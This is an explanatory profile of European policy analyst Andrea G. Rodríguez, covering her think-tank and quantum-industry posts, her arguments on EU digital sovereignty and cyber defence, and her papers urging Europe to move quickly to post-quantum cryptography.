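# Andrea G. Rodríguez: career and views on European digital policy

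## Who is Andrea G. Rodríguez, and what posts has Rodríguez held?

Andrea G. Rodríguez is a Spanish analyst of European technology policy. She studies cybersecurity, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology, and in particular what the European Union (EU) should do about them. She has two main posts. She is an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. She also leads ImpaQT, a consortium in Delft, the Netherlands, whose members build parts for quantum computers, and chairs its governing board. Her CEPS staff profile, *Andrea G. Rodríguez*, lists both posts, along with teaching at the Catholic University of Lille in France.

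The most recent dated confirmation of the CEPS post is from March 2026, when CEPS named her, with the same title, as moderator of *How to unlock European leadership in the quantum computing domain?*, a session at its Ideas Lab event with Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and three executives from the quantum sector. CEPS gives the date as 3 March without a year, but its description says an EU Quantum Act is still to come in the first half of 2026, so the year is 2026. No announcement of a later move had been found by early December 2026.

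Her exact title at ImpaQT is less certain. An October 2025 company press release, published by the trade news site The Quantum Insider as *Qilimanjaro Joins IMPAQT Tech Consortium* (2025), lists her as "Acting" chair. Her CEPS profile and a speaker biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Andrea G. Rodriguez*, omit "Acting". Neither profile is dated, so it is unclear whether the board has since confirmed her or the profiles simply use the shorter title.

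Many web pages still give an older job. Author and speaker pages titled *Andrea G. Rodríguez* at Revista IDEES, TRENDS and Ingeniøren list her as Lead Digital Policy Analyst at the European Policy Centre (EPC), another Brussels think tank, as does a profile on one of the EPC's own sites. She did hold that post, but she had left it by 17 January 2025, when the EPC published her paper *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe II* (Rodríguez, 2025). The paper's author note identifies her as an Associate Researcher at CEPS, and CEPS also describes the EPC job as a past position.

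### Education and the years at CIDOB

The European Policy Centre's (EPC) *Andrea García Rodríguez* gives the fullest account of her education and shows that the initial stands for García. She took an honours degree in international relations at the Complutense University of Madrid, with stays at Charles University in Prague and National Taiwan University in Taipei. She also has a joint master's degree in security, intelligence and strategic studies from the University of Glasgow, Dublin City University and Charles University, specialising in security and technology. The EPC gives no years for either degree. Both degrees are in politics and security, and her later papers accordingly deal with laws, budgets and the division of work between institutions, with little on the design of algorithms.

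The earliest employer listed in her biographies is CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs. She was a project manager there and Lead Researcher of the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence, a project on how cities use AI.

CIDOB is an independent research centre for international affairs with an unusual interest in cities. In its annual report for 2021, CIDOB sets out research on geopolitics and security, migration, sustainable development, and "global cities", which it treats as places that try out answers to worldwide problems. An observatory of urban AI fits easily there. The report is also frank that the centre wants to affect decisions as well as study them. One of its methods, since 2001, has been the working breakfast, at which a guest speaks to as many as a hundred people from government, political parties, universities, companies and the press. (The pandemic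 stopped the breakfasts in 2021.)

None of the biographies dates the CIDOB job. She had moved on by the spring of 2022 at the latest.

### The European Policy Centre

The earliest dated record of Rodríguez at the European Policy Centre (EPC) is from 12 May 2022, when, according to the EPC's list of activities, the Brussels office of the UK Law Societies republished her commentary on the war in Ukraine and EU cyber policy. Her full title was Lead Digital Policy Analyst for the EU Digital Agenda. Inside Quantum Technology, a conference organiser, gave the same title in February 2023, and she still held the post when the EPC recorded a podcast about European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's September 2023 State of the Union speech. She therefore left between that autumn and January 2025.

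Staff at a think tank of this kind choose a question that the EU institutions face or soon will, research it, bring together officials, companies and academics who know about it, and publish their conclusions. One of the interested parties often helps fund the work.

Both of Rodríguez's papers on quantum computers and data security came from "Europe's Quantum Frontier", a project the EPC set up as a task force of people from industry and policymaking. Its founding partner, the Dutch quantum technology organisation Quantum Delta NL, supported the EPC's work on the project. The first paper, *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe* (Rodríguez, 2023), drew on a workshop, interviews and research. The sequel drew on another workshop, more interviews and notes she took during 2024.

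The EPC calls both of these discussion papers. A discussion paper is a short study for policymakers that describes a problem, assesses the available instruments and usually ends with recommendations. The 2025 paper has seven, on topics such as public procurement and funding. Discussion papers have no official standing, and the EPC states in a disclaimer that the views are the author's alone and that a funder's support is not an endorsement.

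The EPC published both papers under its Europe's Political Economy Programme, which evidently covers cybersecurity, quantum technology and the question of who should pay for new infrastructure.

### How think tanks feed into EU law

Recommendations of this sort matter only if they reach the three institutions that make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes nearly all legislation. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the member states' governments sit. Each can demand changes, and under the ordinary procedure a law passes only when both have approved the same text. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, while each member state has to write a directive's aims into national law, which takes longer and leaves more room for differences between countries.

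A think tank has no vote in this process, but it can supply arguments and wording, often most usefully before the Commission has finished its draft. Interest in the EU Quantum Act began before the proposal was published. Stefano De Luca and Clément Evroux, of the European Parliament's research service, had a briefing for members, *Quantum act* (2026), ready by 20 November 2026, four days before the proposal was due. The European Commission, in *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, then presented the act as a way to turn quantum research into products, strengthen supply chains and prepare Europe's digital systems for post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are believed to resist attack by quantum computers). Parliament and the Council still had to consider the proposal.

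Advice can also come after the official text is out. In June 2025 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which the member states coordinate on cybersecurity, published a roadmap for the move to post-quantum cryptography. By the end of September a task force had responded in CEPS's *Task Force Comments on the NIS CG Roadmap on PQC Transition* (2025). Its 28 participating organisations included companies, universities, civil society groups, and EU institutions and agencies, so some of the advice was going to an administration whose own staff had taken part. This is normal in Brussels, and it makes a think tank's separate influence hard to measure.

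### CEPS, ImpaQT and the QUST network

Rodríguez was one of that task force's three rapporteurs, the people who record and write up a group's work, according to CEPS's *Strengthening the EU transition to a Quantum Safe World*. The final report, *Strengthening the EU transition to a quantum-safe world* (Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues, 2025), published that December, lists four authors, and she is not among them. Her post at CEPS is in a research unit called GRID.

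The Delft job is different because ImpaQT belongs to the industry. *€600,000 For Unique Collaboration To Make South Holland a Global Supplier* (The Quantum Insider, 2021) reports that it began in 2021 with six companies and €600,000. In *Dutch companies join hands to supply commercial quantum computers*, Paul van Gerven explained that each member would concentrate on one component, and that the components would fit together into a working machine that could later grow. Large firms such as IBM and Google, by contrast, were building quantum computers with parts not designed for the purpose. Daan Kuitenbrouwer of Delft Circuits, one of the six companies, argued that this would eventually stop working, and said that Google did not have 25 people working full-time on cabling alone.

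Specialisation is useful only if the parts work together, so much of ImpaQT's work is on common interfaces that let one company's control electronics run another company's processor. Delft Circuits, Orange Quantum Systems, Qblox and QuantWare founded the present cooperative. By October 2025 its members also included TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Qilimanjaro, a Barcelona company that builds complete quantum computers. Rodríguez welcomed Qilimanjaro, arguing that a firm that assembles whole systems knows what end users need and can help component makers design for those needs. ImpaQT was also building a laboratory where companies could test new components against its interfaces and compare their performance.

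ImpaQT also runs an organisation called QUST, and the OECD names Rodríguez as QUST's lead. The name is short for "Quantum & Semicon aan de Kust", or quantum and semiconductors on the coast. InnovationQuarter, one of the bodies that supported its founding, announced the network on 27 March 2025 in *New QUST Network Connects Semicon and Quantum Companies in Zuid-Holland* (2025). The province of South Holland has a strong quantum cluster and a strong chip industry that had had little to do with each other. Quantum companies can make devices in a laboratory but struggle to produce them reliably in a factory, which chip makers know how to do. InnovationQuarter also expects the very precise measuring methods of quantum researchers to help in chip production. Participants include NXP, a large chip manufacturer, and Delft University of Technology, and the province helps with funding.

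Rodríguez has ties to the quantum industry she writes about. Quantum Delta NL supported the EPC project behind both quantum papers, as the 2025 paper acknowledges at the front, and ImpaQT developed within the Quantum Delta hub in Delft. Rodríguez now speaks for companies that stand to gain from European spending on quantum technology. Their business overlaps only partly with her best-known recommendations, since ImpaQT began with hardware for quantum computers, while the papers are chiefly about protecting data from such computers.

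### Advisory roles, teaching and recognition

Her advisory work began in security. She was one of 14 members of the Young Leaders group that advised NATO during NATO 2030, the alliance's review of its future, and she sat on the programme committee of the European Cybersecurity Forum (CYBERSEC), a conference. More recent biographies also list working groups at NATO's Science and Technology Organization and at CEN-CENELEC, the joint name of two European standards bodies. In standards work, engineers and companies agree on the specifications that products from different makers have to meet, which bears directly on what ImpaQT is trying to do.

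At Lille she teaches two subjects, Cybersecurity and Security and Technology.

Rodríguez received two recognitions in 2021, before her first recorded work at the EPC. The Young Professionals Summit at the Brussels Forum, an international affairs conference, named her a "NextGen Leader". Spain's Cybervolunteers Foundation put her on a list of 13 Spanish women to follow in technology, an initiative supported by the ministry responsible for social affairs and the 2030 Agenda.

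### Audiences

Rodríguez addressed a wide range of audiences in mid-2022. According to the European Policy Centre, she took part in a session of the UK House of Lords committee on digital fraud on 6 June. On 16 June she presented a paper on European cybersecurity strategy at an event organised by Microsoft. She spoke about digital sovereignty at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, on 21 June, and joined a panel on the EU, NATO and cybersecurity at the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub in Berlin on 29 June. In July she published an article in *Política Exterior*, a Spanish foreign affairs magazine, and moderated a panel at a summer school on technology diplomacy in Barcelona.

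From autumn 2022, Rodríguez spent more of her time on quantum technology. According to the European Policy Centre, she took part in a workshop that September at a forum run by the Technical University of Munich with Yale and two other American universities. In October she gave an interview to the news site EURACTIV about the sites the Commission had chosen for Europe's first quantum computers. In March 2023 she moderated a panel for the UK's mission to the EU and spoke on quantum communications at an industry conference in The Hague. She was later a speaker at an OECD event, where the other speakers included Spain's secretary of state for science and the chief quantum expert of the Danish foreign ministry. She was listed there as the chair of ImpaQT, and her think-tank posts were mentioned only in her biography.

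## What has Rodríguez argued about AI and Europe's digital power?

Before Rodríguez turned to quantum technology, much of her work was about how the EU could gain more digital sovereignty. This is the ability of a state or the EU to make decisions about the technology it depends on without foreign suppliers or governments constraining it. She argues, roughly, that the EU should regulate technology and also build more of it, with partners where it cannot manage alone. AI comes up in this work mostly as one of several technologies over which the great powers compete.

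The term has no settled meaning in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen defined it as the EU's capacity to make its own choices, based on its values and respecting its own rules, as Colomina reported in *Europa, la tercera vía de la transformación tecnológica* (2021). At the EuroDIG conference session *The European vision of digital sovereignty* (2022), a moderator asked four speakers for a one-sentence definition and got four different answers. Werner Stengg, an adviser to Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, spoke of control over the digital transformation. Alberto Di Felice of DigitalEurope, a trade association that also represents large American companies, spoke of building and keeping expertise in critical technologies. Good laws could take Europe quite far towards sovereignty as Stengg defined it, but Di Felice's definition also requires engineers.

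### A middle-ranking digital power

Rodríguez made her main argument in a two-page article she was working on in April 2021 for that year's CIDOB international yearbook. She gives three reasons why sovereignty had become a strategic question for the member states: foreign companies hold much of Europe's sensitive data, Silicon Valley exploits data with little restraint, and China appears to have taken the lead in AI and other new technologies.

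Rodríguez's most specific claim about AI concerns China. She argues that democratic governments learn what people want because information circulates freely and citizens can complain. A government that censors its public loses that source of knowledge. In her account, mass surveillance combined with AI could replace it, allowing the state to detect what people really want without ending censorship. China can then present its centralised system abroad as a workable alternative to liberal democracy.

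Rodríguez describes the American side as "surveillance capitalism", a term that the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularized. It refers to companies extracting, processing and selling personal data, which harms individual rights and, Rodríguez adds, the security of states.

She extends this argument to national security. Chinese firms supply European telecoms networks and a few American firms dominate cloud storage, and sensitive information could leak through either. Europe depends on them because it lacks large technology companies of its own. Her remedy is strategic autonomy, by which she means having enough room to act, and enough essential capabilities, to run political, economic and social life without relying on third parties. She applies this to institutions, infrastructure, society and the development of new technology. With that autonomy, Europe could mediate between a highly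 centralised Chinese model and a decentralised American one, and so establish itself as a middle-ranking digital power.

The two labels are a little awkward. Rodríguez herself complains that power over data is concentrated in a few hands in California, so "decentralised" can only mean that the American state does not run the system. It is also unclear why Washington or Beijing would want a mediator. But EU law is a useful instrument because foreign companies want to sell to Europe's large market.

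Companies that change their products to satisfy EU law sometimes keep the changes elsewhere, because running two versions is expensive. Rodríguez relies on this "Brussels effect" when she discusses Gaia-X, a project for a federation of European cloud services. She saw the project as promising but flawed, partly because France and Germany started it instead of the EU as a whole, and partly because the planned participation of Amazon and Google showed how far Europe lacked capacity of its own. But she thought that taking part might change how these companies work internally and so help spread European digital rights.

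This lets the EU influence how a supplier behaves for as long as the supplier wants European customers, but it does not provide an alternative if the supplier leaves, raises its prices or has to obey a foreign government. Rules therefore get Europe only part of the way to sovereignty as defined above, and Rodríguez does not claim that they do more. She thinks the EU has done well at protecting rights online and coordinating cybersecurity but still needs to strengthen its technological capabilities. She wants European-made alternatives in key digital sectors, and warns that Europe will otherwise keep integrating technology that others have already built in their own way. The article gives little detail on how to achieve this. She asks for a common strategy, more debate and then the necessary resources, but does not say how much money is needed or who should provide it.

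### Regulation without industry

Carme Colomina, a colleague of Rodríguez at CIDOB, objected in the same yearbook that regulation alone cannot guarantee technological independence. She argued that the EU is closer as a technological power to India, Japan or South Korea than to the United States or China. According to United Nations figures she cited, the United States and China had over 75% of the cloud market and 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest technology platforms, while Europe had 3.6% of that value. The figures are old now, but they describe the situation when Rodríguez was writing.

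Francesca Bria, then president of Italy's National Innovation Fund, divided the world much as Rodríguez did. At the EuroDIG session she contrasted "big tech" in Silicon Valley with the "big state" in China and wanted Europe to offer "big democracy". She praised the EU's new laws but thought the EU needed more than regulatory power. It also needed, in her view, an industrial policy and a great deal of investment.

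Rodríguez gave her own answer at another session the same day, 21 June 2022. She said that European policy needed to fill gaps and build bridges. The gaps are in digital infrastructure, where Europe lags behind the United States and China. The bridges should connect researchers with policymakers, public bodies with companies, and the EU with other countries. In her view, Europe had so far concentrated more on the gaps. The session's transcript, EuroDIG's *Digital sovereignty* (2022), comes from rough live captions, and the summary in Digital Watch's *Digital sovereignty* (2022) is easier to follow.

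Her emphasis on bridges makes her version of sovereignty fairly open. She said that Europe cannot do everything itself, so it should be able to act alone in key areas and cooperate elsewhere. Besides the usual allies, she mentioned India, Japan and South Korea. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks sovereignty means making everything at home, but a weaker one to Colomina, because a partner is also a foreign supplier and Rodríguez said that Europe still had to decide which partnerships it wanted.

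She distinguished this from the Chinese idea of "cyber sovereignty", under which each state chooses how to regulate the internet and no other state may interfere. Rodríguez called it very dangerous to extend territorial sovereignty to cyberspace in this way. She asked what role civil society would have, and what would protect internet freedoms, if a state could control everything that happens online within its borders. She gave Russia's 2019 internet sovereignty law as an example of a government using foreign cyber threats to justify tighter control.

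The other panellists worried more about European regulation. Florence G'Sell, a law professor, wondered whether the EU was passing too many laws at once. Johannes Thumfart, a researcher, argued that Europe's real problem was its lack of investment and infrastructure. He said that regulating is cheap for politicians and looks good in the press. He and Jaromír Novák, an adviser to the Czech industry minister, pointed out that large technology companies can afford to comply, while small European ones often cannot. The moderator then asked whether policymakers understood these risks. Rodríguez asked to hear Novák first, and the session ended before the moderator came back to her.

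Ten days later she published "Una política digital dual para la UE" ("A dual digital policy for the EU") in *Política Exterior*. The European Policy Centre describes it only as an article on the EU's digital policy. Given the timing, "dual" may well refer to gaps and bridges, but that is a guess.

By 2026, Brussels had largely accepted the argument for industrial capacity. EuroDIG's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which contains that year's conference messages, describes Europe's dependence on outside technology as a strategic vulnerability but also calls on Europe to keep the internet open. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package. According to Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* (2026), it consists of two proposed laws, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap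 for digital technology and AI in the energy system.

One of the proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0, would limit permit approvals to 12 months and allow state aid for types of chip facility that the EU does not yet have. The 2023 Chips Act mobilised more than €52 billion in public and private investment, but the EU still depends on other countries for advanced chip manufacturing and chip design, which suggests that investment reduces this dependence slowly.

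The other, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also turns sovereignty into something a public body can ask for when it buys cloud or AI services, by setting four levels of assurance:

- Level 1: the provider processes and stores the data within the EU.
- Level 2: the provider also shows that it is independent of third countries and is open about its software supply chain.
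- Level 3: owners within the EU control the provider, which has to meet further criteria such as the citizenship of its staff. The Commission can still recognise providers from outside the EU.
- Level 4: the provider has full control over its software supply chain, with no interference from third countries.

Each public body would choose a level after assessing its own risks. An American cloud company with a data centre in Europe could presumably reach level 1, so a body that chose that level could still have the dependence that worried Rodríguez in 2021. Level 3 is closer to what she wanted, with European control as the rule and some room for trusted partners. There is no sign that the Commission took any of this from her, and Colomina and Bria were making similar arguments at the time. The first Chips Act took about two years to pass, and Digital Watch expects long negotiations again.

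### Enforcement and cyber defence

Rodríguez also argued, before a House of Lords committee in June 2022, that a law gives the EU little power if nobody enforces it. (The transcript, House of Lords' *Fraud Act 2006 and digital fraud* (2022), is uncorrected, so neither members nor witnesses had had a chance to fix errors.) She said the EU is very ambitious, but enforcement tends to be the big question. Her example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The authority in the country where a company is based enforces it. Most platforms are based in Ireland, so the Irish authority had more work than it could handle and cases ran late.

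Rodríguez feared that the Digital Services Act, the EU's then-new law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, would go the same way. Her own description of the law gives some reason to doubt this. The Commission itself supervises platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, and national authorities supervise the rest, so supervision of the largest companies no longer depends on one small country's regulator. But the Commission could become overloaded too, and she said the problem is always resources such as staff and time. The other witness, Markko Künnapu of the Estonian justice ministry, was concerned that criminals might move to smaller platforms.

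Her most controversial proposal that year was about military and civil cyber defence. *Lessons from the Ukrainian cyber front*, a commentary she wrote for the European Policy Centre a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, starts with the attack on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which cut off customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Power grids, payments and armies all use satellites, yet satellite operators had fewer cybersecurity duties than energy companies. She therefore wanted the EU to quickly adopt the NIS 2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for essential and important organisations, because the draft classed space as an essential sector. The directive came into force in January 2023. She also wanted the EU to speed up its planned Joint Cyber Unit and have it work with the rapid response teams that some member states already ran together.

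Rodríguez made a controversial case for active cyber defence, which can include "hacking back", or breaking into the attacker's own network. She argued that this could limit the spread of stolen data, reveal who the attacker was and which tools they used, and make future attacks harder to carry out. She acknowledged that the other side might misread a defensive intrusion and escalate. To address this, she proposed a framework that gives everyone legal and operational certainty, but she did not say which intrusions it should allow, which her critics and supporters would have to agree on.

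She was also one of three leads of a working group for the European Cyber Agora, a forum run by Microsoft, the German Marshall Fund and EU Cyber Direct. To connect research with policy, the group proposed a list of outside experts whom EU institutions could consult at short notice, and fellowships placing researchers in EU bodies for up to six months. Its conclusions, published in European Cyber Agora's *Brussels Communiqué 2022 & Conclusions of the Working Groups* (2022), also called for a permanent Cyber Foresight Unit to map weaknesses, rank possible scenarios and organise simulations of major incidents. The group argued that existing foresight work often overlooks cyber threats because it looks at geopolitics as a whole. The experts and fellows would come largely from universities and think tanks, so the group was recommending a larger role for people like its own members.

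### Artificial intelligence

In *Introducción* (2021), Francesc Fàbregues and Oriol Farrés, who coordinated CIDOB's 2021 yearbook, describe a piece by Rodríguez that seems to address AI policy more directly. They say it discusses how AI could give middle powers such as Spain new openings in foreign policy and a chance to lead in making new kinds of law, starting from priorities such as multilateralism. They mention only one piece by her. Her article on Europe's digital power also refers to a middle power but does not discuss Spain, so either the coordinators described that article loosely or there is a second one. No separate text has turned up.

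Her other AI work at CIDOB was for the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence. CIDOB founded it in summer 2021 with Barcelona, Amsterdam and London, as part of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights and with support from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities. It aims to encourage research on the ethical use of AI in cities and to spread good practice. The observatory wants urban algorithms to be fair, transparent, sustainable and secure, and to respect people's digital rights.

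The observatory's first project was the Atlas of Urban Artificial Intelligence, a public collection of AI projects from cities around the world, for researchers, local officials and interested residents. The observatory assesses each project against its ethical principles before including it, so cities can use the Atlas to find examples of good practice but not to judge how common bad practice is. Barcelona City Council's *Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence* does not give the number of projects at launch. The launch took place on 20 July, but the page does not make the year clear. If it was 2022, Rodríguez had already moved to the EPC. It is also unclear which parts of the observatory's work she did as Lead Researcher.

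Rodríguez has commented only briefly on AI regulation. In the 2021 yearbook she cited the Commission's newly proposed AI Act as good evidence that the EU was protecting its citizens' rights online. She told the House of Lords committee that the Digital Services Act would require online advertisements to show who was behind them and why the personalisation algorithm had chosen a particular user. Her work on AI deals with surveillance, rights, the conduct of cities and platforms, and the balance of power between states. She appears not to have written or spoken about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) or catastrophic risks from AI.

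## Why does Rodríguez say Europe must prepare for quantum computers now?

Rodríguez says Europe must prepare now mainly because an attack on encrypted data can begin years before any computer can break the encryption. In what she calls a harvest attack, the attacker copies and stores the data now, then decrypts it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. If she is right, the EU must change its encryption before such a computer is built. Her two EPC papers are about how to make that change.

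### Why a quantum computer would break today's encryption

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. Although multiplying the primes is easy, recovering them from the product is extremely hard because in RSA-2048, a common version, the product has up to 617 digits.

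In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor designed a quantum algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). The algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, a pattern that repeats every 4 steps. Half of 4 is 2, so the next step is to raise 2 to the power of 2, which gives 4. The numbers on either side of that result, 3 and 5, are the prime factors of 15. With larger numbers the two neighbours usually only share a factor with the original, but a quick calculation extracts it. For a 617-digit number the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by trying one power after another. A quantum computer can process many powers together and make them interfere so that the length of the pattern stands out.

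Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different puzzle. A computer adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. The secret number is the private key. This puzzle also contains a repeating pattern, so Shor's algorithm breaks it too.

No machine can yet run the algorithm at this scale. Farkas reports that the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025. In late 2026 the French company Alice & Bob lowered the estimate to under 23,000 for its own type of qubit, with a running time of just over three days. These estimates are for designs that exist only on paper. Physical qubits make many errors, so engineers combine them into more reliable "logical" qubits. An attack needs about 1,400 logical qubits, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*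 (2025). In 2026 the company Infleqtion ran 30, using a method that could detect errors but not correct them, according to Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026).

### How a harvest attack works

Suppose a ministry sends a file in 2023 that must stay secret until 2043. An attacker copies the encrypted traffic, including the opening exchange in which the two computers agreed on a key. In 2031 the attacker gains access to a quantum computer, works out the key and reads the file, 12 years too early. Changing the ministry's encryption in 2025 would not have protected this file, because the attacker's copy would still have the old encryption.

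Rodríguez's own examples are laws that keep state documents secret for decades. A 2022 Belgian law declassifies documents after 20, 30 or 50 years, depending on how secret they are, and France generally opens its documents after 50. In November 2023, Rodríguez told a conference on post-quantum cryptography (PQC) that it was already too late to prevent harvest attacks, though Europe could still limit the damage. She cites no documented attack, and silent copying is hard to detect. But in December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) stated that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, in an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

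Michele Mosca, a researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has a simple rule for how early to start. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, compares three lengths of time: the years the data must stay secret (x), the years it takes to move to new encryption (y), and the years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists (z). The data is safe only if

x + y < z

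The reason is that the last file sent under the old encryption goes out y years from now and must then stay secret for another x years. In the example above, x is 20 and z is 8, so the ministry fails the test even if switching encryption takes no time. If switching takes five years, the last file sent under the old encryption loses 17 years of secrecy. A government can do little about z, and the law often fixes x. Rodríguez's recommendations mostly aim to shorten y.

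### How the forecasts have turned out

In the 2023 paper, Rodríguez gave quantum computers a 1 in 7 chance of breaking the most widely used cryptographic systems by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. The figures come from a report that Mosca wrote for a Toronto research body and that was announced in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* (2016).

As of December 2026, no publicly known quantum computer has broken RSA-2048. This is consistent with the forecast, which put the chance of this outcome at 6 in 7. But the figure was seven years old when Rodríguez used it, and the institute had been surveying experts on the same question since 2019. Its 2023 survey put the chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 within five years at about 11%, even on the interpretation most favourable to the technology (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*).

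The 2031 date now looks early too, though less clearly. In the latest survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15, so the chance reaches 50% in the second half of the 2030s. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) expects it sooner. In April 2026 he repeated a 2023 estimate of a 50% chance that a publicly known machine will break RSA-2048 by 2032, and that a secret one will by 2029.

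Rodríguez has sometimes been more confident than her source. In her conference slides, she expresses "high confidence" that the effects will be felt during the European Commission's 2024–2029 term. That does not follow from an even chance by 2031 unless harvest attacks themselves count as an effect. In the 2025 paper, she gives 2030 as the estimated date for attacks on encryption and later mentions assessments that point to 2027. Her footnote for 2027 leads back to Mosca's 2016 report, whose headline dates were 2026 and 2031.

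In 2026 a threat to encryption came from AI rather than quantum computers. Researchers at Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two companies announced the findings on 5 December and said the new American post-quantum standards are unaffected, but they have not published their methods. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, as Tsai also reports.

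This strengthens Rodríguez's argument, although she did not foresee it. An attacker who stored encrypted traffic in 2023 can decrypt it with any method that works, so z in Mosca's rule may be shorter than the quantum forecasts suggest.

### The 2023 paper: a late start in Europe

Quantum Delta NL supported the project behind both papers, which carry the EPC's disclaimer. The first paper compares Europe with the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for PQC methods in 2016. By 2022 NIST had chosen four, and it planned to finish the standards in 2024. Also in 2022, Congress passed a law on moving government data to PQC, and the White House told federal agencies to list the cryptography they used. Rodríguez found no equivalent plan at EU level. The Commission had set aside €11 million for PQC research, with results due in 2026,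 two years after NIST expected to finish. Europe had the expertise, since 13 of the 19 researchers behind NIST's four choices worked at European institutions.

The EU had instead concentrated on EuroQCI, its planned secure network for governments and critical infrastructure. All 27 member states had signed up. It uses quantum key distribution (QKD), a way to share encryption keys by sending quantum states, so that the two sides can detect an eavesdropper. Rodríguez argued that the project's promise was distracting policymakers from present needs. She doubted it would be running by its 2027 target, and pointed out that even a finished network would leave out much of the economy, including many of the suppliers through which attackers get in.

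Her comparison shows that the EU was doing a lot about QKD and little about PQC, but not that the first caused the second. The Commission might have neglected PQC even without EuroQCI. Her practical point holds either way, because a network due in 2027 could not protect a file sent in 2023.

She made six recommendations:

1. An EU Coordinated Action Plan, with goals and dates, that also monitors national plans for moving to PQC.
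2. A group of national experts within ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to share good practice and identify obstacles.
3. Help in deciding which systems to move first, and a push for cryptographic agility.
4. Political coordination on which technologies to use and for what purpose.
5. Technical coordination on research gaps, such as the equipment QKD needs for long distances.
6. Possible use of "sandboxes", or controlled test environments, to speed up early uses of quantum technology.

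Most of this work is coordination, because Rodríguez expected countries to move at different speeds. Some smaller states have only a small team that is already busy with existing cybersecurity law, and a weak point in one country can expose the others. Organisations also first have to find out where they use encryption, and she wanted companies to help develop tools that scan for it.

Cryptographic agility means building systems so that one encryption method can quickly replace another that proves weak. Rodríguez wanted it because nobody had been able to test PQC against a real quantum computer, and researchers had already found flaws in some of NIST's candidates. Later events have supported this advice. In December 2026, after Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards without breaking them in practice, Otto (2026) called agility the real measure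 of readiness in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

### The 2025 paper: suppliers, deadlines and money

The sequel starts from the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company whose customers included government agencies. Attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates, and customers installed the update because they trusted the company. The campaign began in September 2019, and the victims did not respond until December 2020. Rodríguez concludes that protecting individual organisations is not enough, because an attacker can enter through the least protected supplier.

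Rodríguez doesn't fully explain the link to quantum computers. The SolarWinds attackers did not have to break any encryption. Her example of a quantum version of the attack is faster password guessing, but quantum computers would speed up guessing far less than factoring. Digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine, would be a stronger example. Many depend on RSA or elliptic curves, and an attacker who could forge one with a quantum computer could send out a false update without first breaking into the supplier.

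Rodríguez proposes building on the NIS 2 Directive, which already lists the sectors that matter most, requires each member state to name a responsible authority, and makes organisations assess the risks from their suppliers. She would use the same list to decide who must become quantum-safe first. She also wants an EU-wide database of vulnerable infrastructure. This would prevent duplicated work, but it would also be a very attractive target for spies, and she does not discuss how to protect it.

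Rodríguez proposed that the Commission require risk assessments in key sectors in 2025 and publish a set of PQC tools by that autumn. By the end of 2027, all operators of essential services and all public administrations would have to be able to certify that PQC protects their sensitive information. The US federal deadline was 2035 at the time, and according to Otto an executive order has since moved it to 2030. The American deadline is for the whole transition, so the two are not quite equivalent, but hers was still very ambitious. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to PQC in the first half of 2027, but a hospital or a small town with old equipment would find that much harder.

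Her most practical proposal is probably to require quantum-safe encryption in public procurement. Public contracts often run for years, so a government that buys a system without it today may be stuck with a weak system into the 2030s. She would also add the requirement to the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme.

She proposes drawing the money from existing programmes. InvestEU has a €26.2 billion budget guarantee to attract investment, and the Digital Europe Programme has €1.6 billion for cybersecurity. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre would distribute funds to public bodies and companies. Rodríguez cites an American estimate of $7.1 billion for federal agencies alone but gives no figure for Europe, so it is unclear whether these funds would be enough. It is also unclear what they would pay for, because the summary assigns InvestEU and Digital Europe to PQC in the short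 term, while the full recommendation assigns them to both PQC and QKD.

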